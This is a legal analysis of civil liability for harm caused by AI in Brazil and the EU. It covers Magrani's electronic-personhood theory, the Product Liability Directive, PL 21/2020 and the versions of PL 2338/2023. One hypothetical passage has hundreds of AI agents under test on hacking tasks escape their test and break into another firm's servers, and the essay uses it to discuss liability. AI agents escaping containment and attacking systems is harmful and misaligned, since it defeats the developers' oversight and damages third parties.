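The best part of the proposal, its insurance and funds, doesn't depend on personhood. Negri points out that the law can set money aside for a purpose without creating a new legal person to own it. For decades, Brazil compensated people injured in traffic accidents without treating cars as legal persons. Its compulsory insurance scheme, DPVAT, paid them without proof of fault, even if nobody could identify the vehicle. Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva, who also examined the European proposal, concluded that Brazil did not yet have sufficient grounds for electronic personhood.

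### What Europe did next

Parliament soon changed course. Its October 2020 resolution said that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Parliament wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, while other operators would have to show that they were not at fault. This resolution was also a request to the Commission, not a law, but it offered a solution to Magrani's problem that did not rely on his idea of an electronic person.

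The 2024 Product Liability Directive is binding, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It counts software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut it.

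These rules would greatly help the hospital patient in a claim against the developer, but they have limits. Unless a country decides otherwise, a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may matter for systems that behave in ways their makers did not expect. The directive also does little for claims against a careless hospital. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

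### When hundreds of agents cause the harm

In a hypothetical case, several hundred AI agents that a developer is testing on hacking tasks get out of the test and break into another firm's servers. The firm sues the developer, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A court could link the harm to the developer without knowing what each agent contributed, because all the agents were the developer's. It may be impossible to establish each agent's contribution, which is why the case looks at first like distributed irresponsibility on a large scale. Making each agent an electronic person would only let the firm shift liability to several hundred defendants with no money.

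It is harder to decide which rule applies. The allegation that the attack was foreseeable resembles a negligence claim, and the developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. Strict liability would remove that defence. The firm could not use Europe's new directive, because only human beings can claim under it. In Brazil, the developer could argue, like the start-up with the prototype robot, that it had not put the agents on the market. The firm would then have to persuade a judge that testing agents that can hack is inherently risky.

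The causal nexus would be much harder to prove if one company had released the agents' model for anyone to download, a stranger had modified it, and an anonymous user had put it to work. The victim might find nobody to sue except the company, which could blame the other two. A fund financed by AI companies could still compensate the victim.

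## Magrani on Brazil's AI strategy and AI bills

A fund like that would need a statute, and Brazil still has no general law on AI. Magrani has said very little about the bills that would create one, and much more about the national AI strategy, which the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation issued on 6 April 2021. He thought the strategy was poor.

### The national AI strategy

The strategy combines an analysis of Brazil's situation with a list of actions under nine headings, from education to public security. In *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial*, an article for MIT Technology Review Brasil, Magrani (2021) called it late and incomplete. Brazil had been a pioneer with the Marco Civil and its national plan for connected devices, but by 2021 many other countries already had AI strategies. He argued that the government should at least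 have learned from them, but that the result fell below the minimum anyone could expect. He also said the government had ignored what organisations proposed during the public consultation.

Magrani concedes that nothing in the strategy is wrong, but says there is very little in it. He calls it a collage of international themes that leaves basic questions open: where Brazil is vulnerable, where it could compete, what it wants from AI and how it will pay for it. Brazil already develops advanced farming technology, for example, so he asks how AI could improve it. He also asks how the strategy would fit with the smart-city plans of states and municipalities.

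His most practical complaint is that the strategy lacked targets, measures of success, deadlines, dates for review and a division of responsibilities between institutions. If a ministry promises to encourage AI in agriculture without giving a number or a date, for example, nobody can later show that it failed.

The comparison with other countries is the weak part of the article. Magrani says that Brazil's plan was far below the others but doesn't name one, though Canada had published a strategy in 2017 and Germany in 2018. The only foreign text he discusses is the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which was a proposed law rather than a strategy. A law creates duties that authorities and courts can enforce, so almost any statement of what a government means to do would look vague beside it.

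PL 21/2020, the AI bill the Chamber of Deputies had passed six weeks earlier, would have been a fairer comparison. Magrani says only that it was passed with too little public debate.

According to his biography, he advised on the strategy he criticises here, though the article doesn't mention any role. If he did, his own suggestions may have been among those the government ignored. The government answered his question about money in July 2024, when it presented an AI plan for 2024 to 2028 with about R$23 billion of planned investment.

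### His view of the AI Act and his advice to lawmakers

What Magrani liked most in the European draft was its scale of risk. It sorted uses of AI into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk, and banned the last group, which included governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour. He also had four criticisms:

- The bans had many exceptions.
- Some bans depended on showing that a system manipulated or harmed people, which is difficult to prove.
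- The criteria for high risk were not clear or detailed enough.
- People would have no effective way to contest an AI system's decision, and too little scope to demand its reversal or compensation.

The last criticism is the closest to his work on liability, and it still partly applies. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lets people complain to an authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but it doesn't give them a right to compensation. The EU left compensation to the product liability directive and national law.

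Magrani was more positive in *Entrevista a Eduardo Magrani*, an interview with APDPO, a Portuguese association of data protection officers, where he said that Europe seemed to be going in a good direction. The interview is undated, but he gave it after he joined CCA in 2022 and before the EU adopted the Act.

He told the association that lawmakers should first agree on what AI is. A law with a bad definition may achieve nothing or regulate things it should leave alone. A definition that covered all automated decisions, for instance, would include a spreadsheet that sorts invoices. He said lawmakers should then assess the risks of particular uses and decide whether to ban any. They should also fill the gaps that data protection law leaves, because AI can discriminate without using personal data. For example, a program might send fewer ambulances to a poor district based only on statistics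 about the district.

He said that harm from AI can come from many inputs and many people's actions, and that lawmakers should handle liability with great care. This briefly describes the problem of distributed irresponsibility, but he proposed no remedy and did not repeat his 2019 argument for strict liability.

Neither the article nor the interview discusses PL 2338/2023, now Brazil's main AI bill, so neither shows whether he supports it. Two other sources could be mistaken for statements of his views. One is the remarks of Bruno Magrani, a different person, who spoke at a Senate hearing on AI in May 2022 on behalf of Zetta, an association of financial technology companies. The other is a technical note on AI regulation that ITS Rio published in 2024, but Eduardo Magrani had left the institute in 2019. The bills' liability clauses can still be compared with his theory.

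### PL 21/2020 and its fault-based default

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's bill, which the Chamber passed in September 2021, was mostly a list of principles. Under Article 6, liability rules for those who develop and operate AI systems should be fault-based unless another law provided otherwise. The rules should also take into account each participant's actual part in the harm and whether it had made reasonable efforts to follow international standards. Public authorities would remain strictly liable. So would companies that harmed consumers, but only up to their actual part in the harm.

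The default conflicts with Magrani's preference for strict liability, but the limit on each company's share resembles his proposal to divide liability by control. The limit also has the same drawback as his proposal, because someone like the hospital patient in the blood thinner case might have to prove each company's share before anyone paid her.

A Senate commission of jurists reviewed the bill. Danilo Doneda, who had written the preface to Magrani's earlier book, chaired the commission's hearing on liability on 13 May 2022. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), all four specialists on the panel opposed the fault-based default.

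Anderson Schreiber, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, thought the clause made little sense even as a piece of drafting, because it expressed a preference that a later law would have to spell out. He also thought that if Brazilian law favored any type of liability for risky activities, it was strict liability. He opposed any single rule for AI, comparing it to a single rule for every use of medicine, and thought existing law could deal with most cases.

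Caitlin Mulholland, Magrani's former supervisor, stressed how hard fault would be to prove, since a victim would have to identify careless conduct inside a system that may be impossible to explain. She wanted courts to apply the Civil Code's clause on risky activities and, much as Magrani does, mentioned compulsory insurance and compensation funds as alternatives.

Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and professor, made the most useful distinction, between suppliers and users. If she had to choose one rule for manufacturers and technology suppliers, she would choose strict liability. She would not choose a single rule for users, because their situations differ too much. The owner of a fully autonomous car may be only a passenger, but an owner who skipped a software update is in a worse position. A doctor who follows an app's recommendation still decides on the treatment and can't blame the app. Sampaio's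 approach to users fits Magrani's idea of spheres of control better than his scale of autonomy, because it depends on what each person could have done.

Nelson Rosenvald, who spoke for an institute of civil liability scholars, wanted judges to reward companies that take exceptional care, even under strict liability. That would give companies another reason to be careful. But if the reward is lower damages, the victim receives less compensation. It would be better to reduce a regulator's fine instead.

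### The 2023 text: risk decides

The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338 in May 2023. Pacheco (2023) wrote in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* that the bill aimed to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable AI systems. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, sets out the bill's liability rules and compares them with those in the later version.

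Under article 27, a supplier or operator whose AI system caused harm would have to compensate for the harm in full, whatever the system's degree of autonomy. Liability would be strict if the system was high-risk or posed an excessive risk. For all other systems, the law would presume fault, so the supplier or operator would pay unless it proved that it had been careful. Consumer cases would stay under the Consumer Defence Code.

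The jurists' approach is close to that of Magrani, who prefers strict liability and praises the European scale of risk. But they rejected his suggestion that human responsibility decreases as machines become more autonomous. They were right to do so, since a simple program that controls a dam can do more harm than a highly autonomous one that recommends films.

The draft made suppliers and operators strictly liable only "to the extent of their participation in the harm". Mulholland sees this as an advance because it recognised that several companies can contribute to the harm. But it could be a step back for victims, because the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code both make each company liable for the whole amount.

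### The Senate's version: the judge decides

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, according to its official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The text had changed a great deal by then, and the liability articles, as Mulholland quotes them, no longer tie strict liability to high risk. Article 35 leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code. Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special laws, and requires whoever decides which regime applies to consider the system's autonomy, its degree of risk and the nature of the parties.

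Autonomy and risk are therefore factors to weigh, and neither settles the matter.

| Text | Main rule outside consumer cases | Role of autonomy | Role of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020, Chamber version | Fault-based, unless another law provides otherwise | None | None |
| PL 2338/2023, original text | Strict for high risk, presumed fault for the rest | None | Decides the rule |
| PL 2338/2023, Senate version | Civil Code and special laws | One factor | One factor |

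Suppose a farm's autonomous tractor crosses a boundary and wrecks a neighbour's greenhouse, and the neighbour sues the farm. Under the default in PL 21/2020, the neighbour would have to show that the farm was careless, perhaps because it used an old map. Under the 2023 text, the farm would probably have to pay even if it had been careful, because its list of high-risk uses included autonomous vehicles that could injure people.

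Under the Senate's version, the result is hard to predict. The neighbour would argue that a tractor nobody is steering is dangerous, so the farm should be strictly liable. The farm could argue, as Magrani does, that people are less responsible for what a machine decides by itself. Article 36 makes autonomy relevant but does not specify whether more autonomy should make liability stricter or lighter. Of the three texts, this one is closest in form to Magrani's scale, and it has the same problem.

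Article 37 is more important for distributed irresponsibility. Under it, the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a serious disadvantage, or if the way the AI system works makes it excessively hard to prove the conditions for liability, including the causal nexus. In a claim against the developer, the sensor maker and the hospital, the patient could ask the judge to make each of them prove that it did not cause the overdose. A defendant with good records might succeed, but if none could, all three might have to pay.

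Mulholland welcomes this article but points out that it doesn't define how much difficulty is enough. Victims who can afford a technical expert will find it easier to show that a system is opaque, so the rule may help the people who need it least. The criticism is fair, but a judge can apply an imprecise rule, and no other reform in the three texts does more to address Magrani's concern. The 2023 liability article expressly reversed the burden of proof only for systems below high risk.

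Under article 38, the Senate also kept companies liable for harm during supervised trials of new technology. For example, taking part in such a trial would not exempt a start-up from liability for harm caused by a robot it was testing in someone's home.

### Light or strict rules?

The best argument for lighter rules is that strict liability can discourage a technology that is safer than what it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors who set doses by hand seriously harm 10 patients in every 1,000, and a program harms 4. Doctors pay only if they are at fault, perhaps in 2 of the 10 cases. If the program's maker has to pay in all 4, the safer method costs twice as much in compensation, and a hospital may keep the more dangerous one.

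Lighter rules also help small companies that can't easily buy insurance, and developers who can't control what others do with their software. But they leave the 4 injured patients to bear the losses for a benefit that everyone else receives. If the program deserves support, the government could subsidise it or help fund the insurance without leaving the victims uncompensated.

The case for strict rules rests partly on proof, as Mulholland argued in 2022, and partly on what companies do before anyone is hurt. In her 2026 article she argues that the original draft gave companies reasons to assess risks and document decisions, and that the Senate's version removes many of them. The draft's presumption of fault would certainly have given companies such reasons, because a company without records would struggle to show that it had been careful. Records would matter less for high-risk systems, because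 a company could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful, but it would still save money by preventing accidents.

She goes further and suggests that the change served economic interests opposed to stricter liability. That may be so, but the wording of the articles can't prove it. Legislators could also have agreed with Schreiber that existing law was good enough. Mulholland told the jurists in 2022 that using the existing rules was the most suitable approach. Her stronger point now is that those rules contain no guidance for judges on how to deal with causation in systems that produce outputs by probability.

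She describes how judges handled one AI case in the meantime. A professional voice artist sued over an advertising campaign for a São Paulo shopping centre, claiming that it used his voice without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the voice came from an AI tool, Microsoft Azure. In October 2024 the state's appeal court overturned the dismissal and ordered an expert to compare the voices. It held that people who use a commercial AI tool still have a duty of care. The court reached a sensible result without a special AI law, but only after the artist had lost at trial and appealed.

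Brazil would do best to combine the two versions of PL 2338. The 2023 text has the better rule on when liability should be strict, and the Senate's version has the better rule on proof. Neither version would make a robot liable. Magrani applies the word "agent" to machines, but the bill uses "AI agents" to mean developers, suppliers and operators.

### Where PL 2338 stands

The bill has been waiting in the Chamber since the Senate passed it. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, put off a vote until the two houses had talked (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the text, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta had a practical reason to seek agreement first, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it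 goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes.

Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described its rules on paying copyright holders.

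Grandi (2026) reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that on 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. That week the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which is separate from PL 2338 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). No vote on PL 2338 had been reported by 4 December.

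If the deputies don't vote on the bill before the recess, it will survive the change of legislature on 1 February 2027, because under its rules the Chamber doesn't shelve bills that came from the Senate. Ribeiro's report could still change the liability articles.
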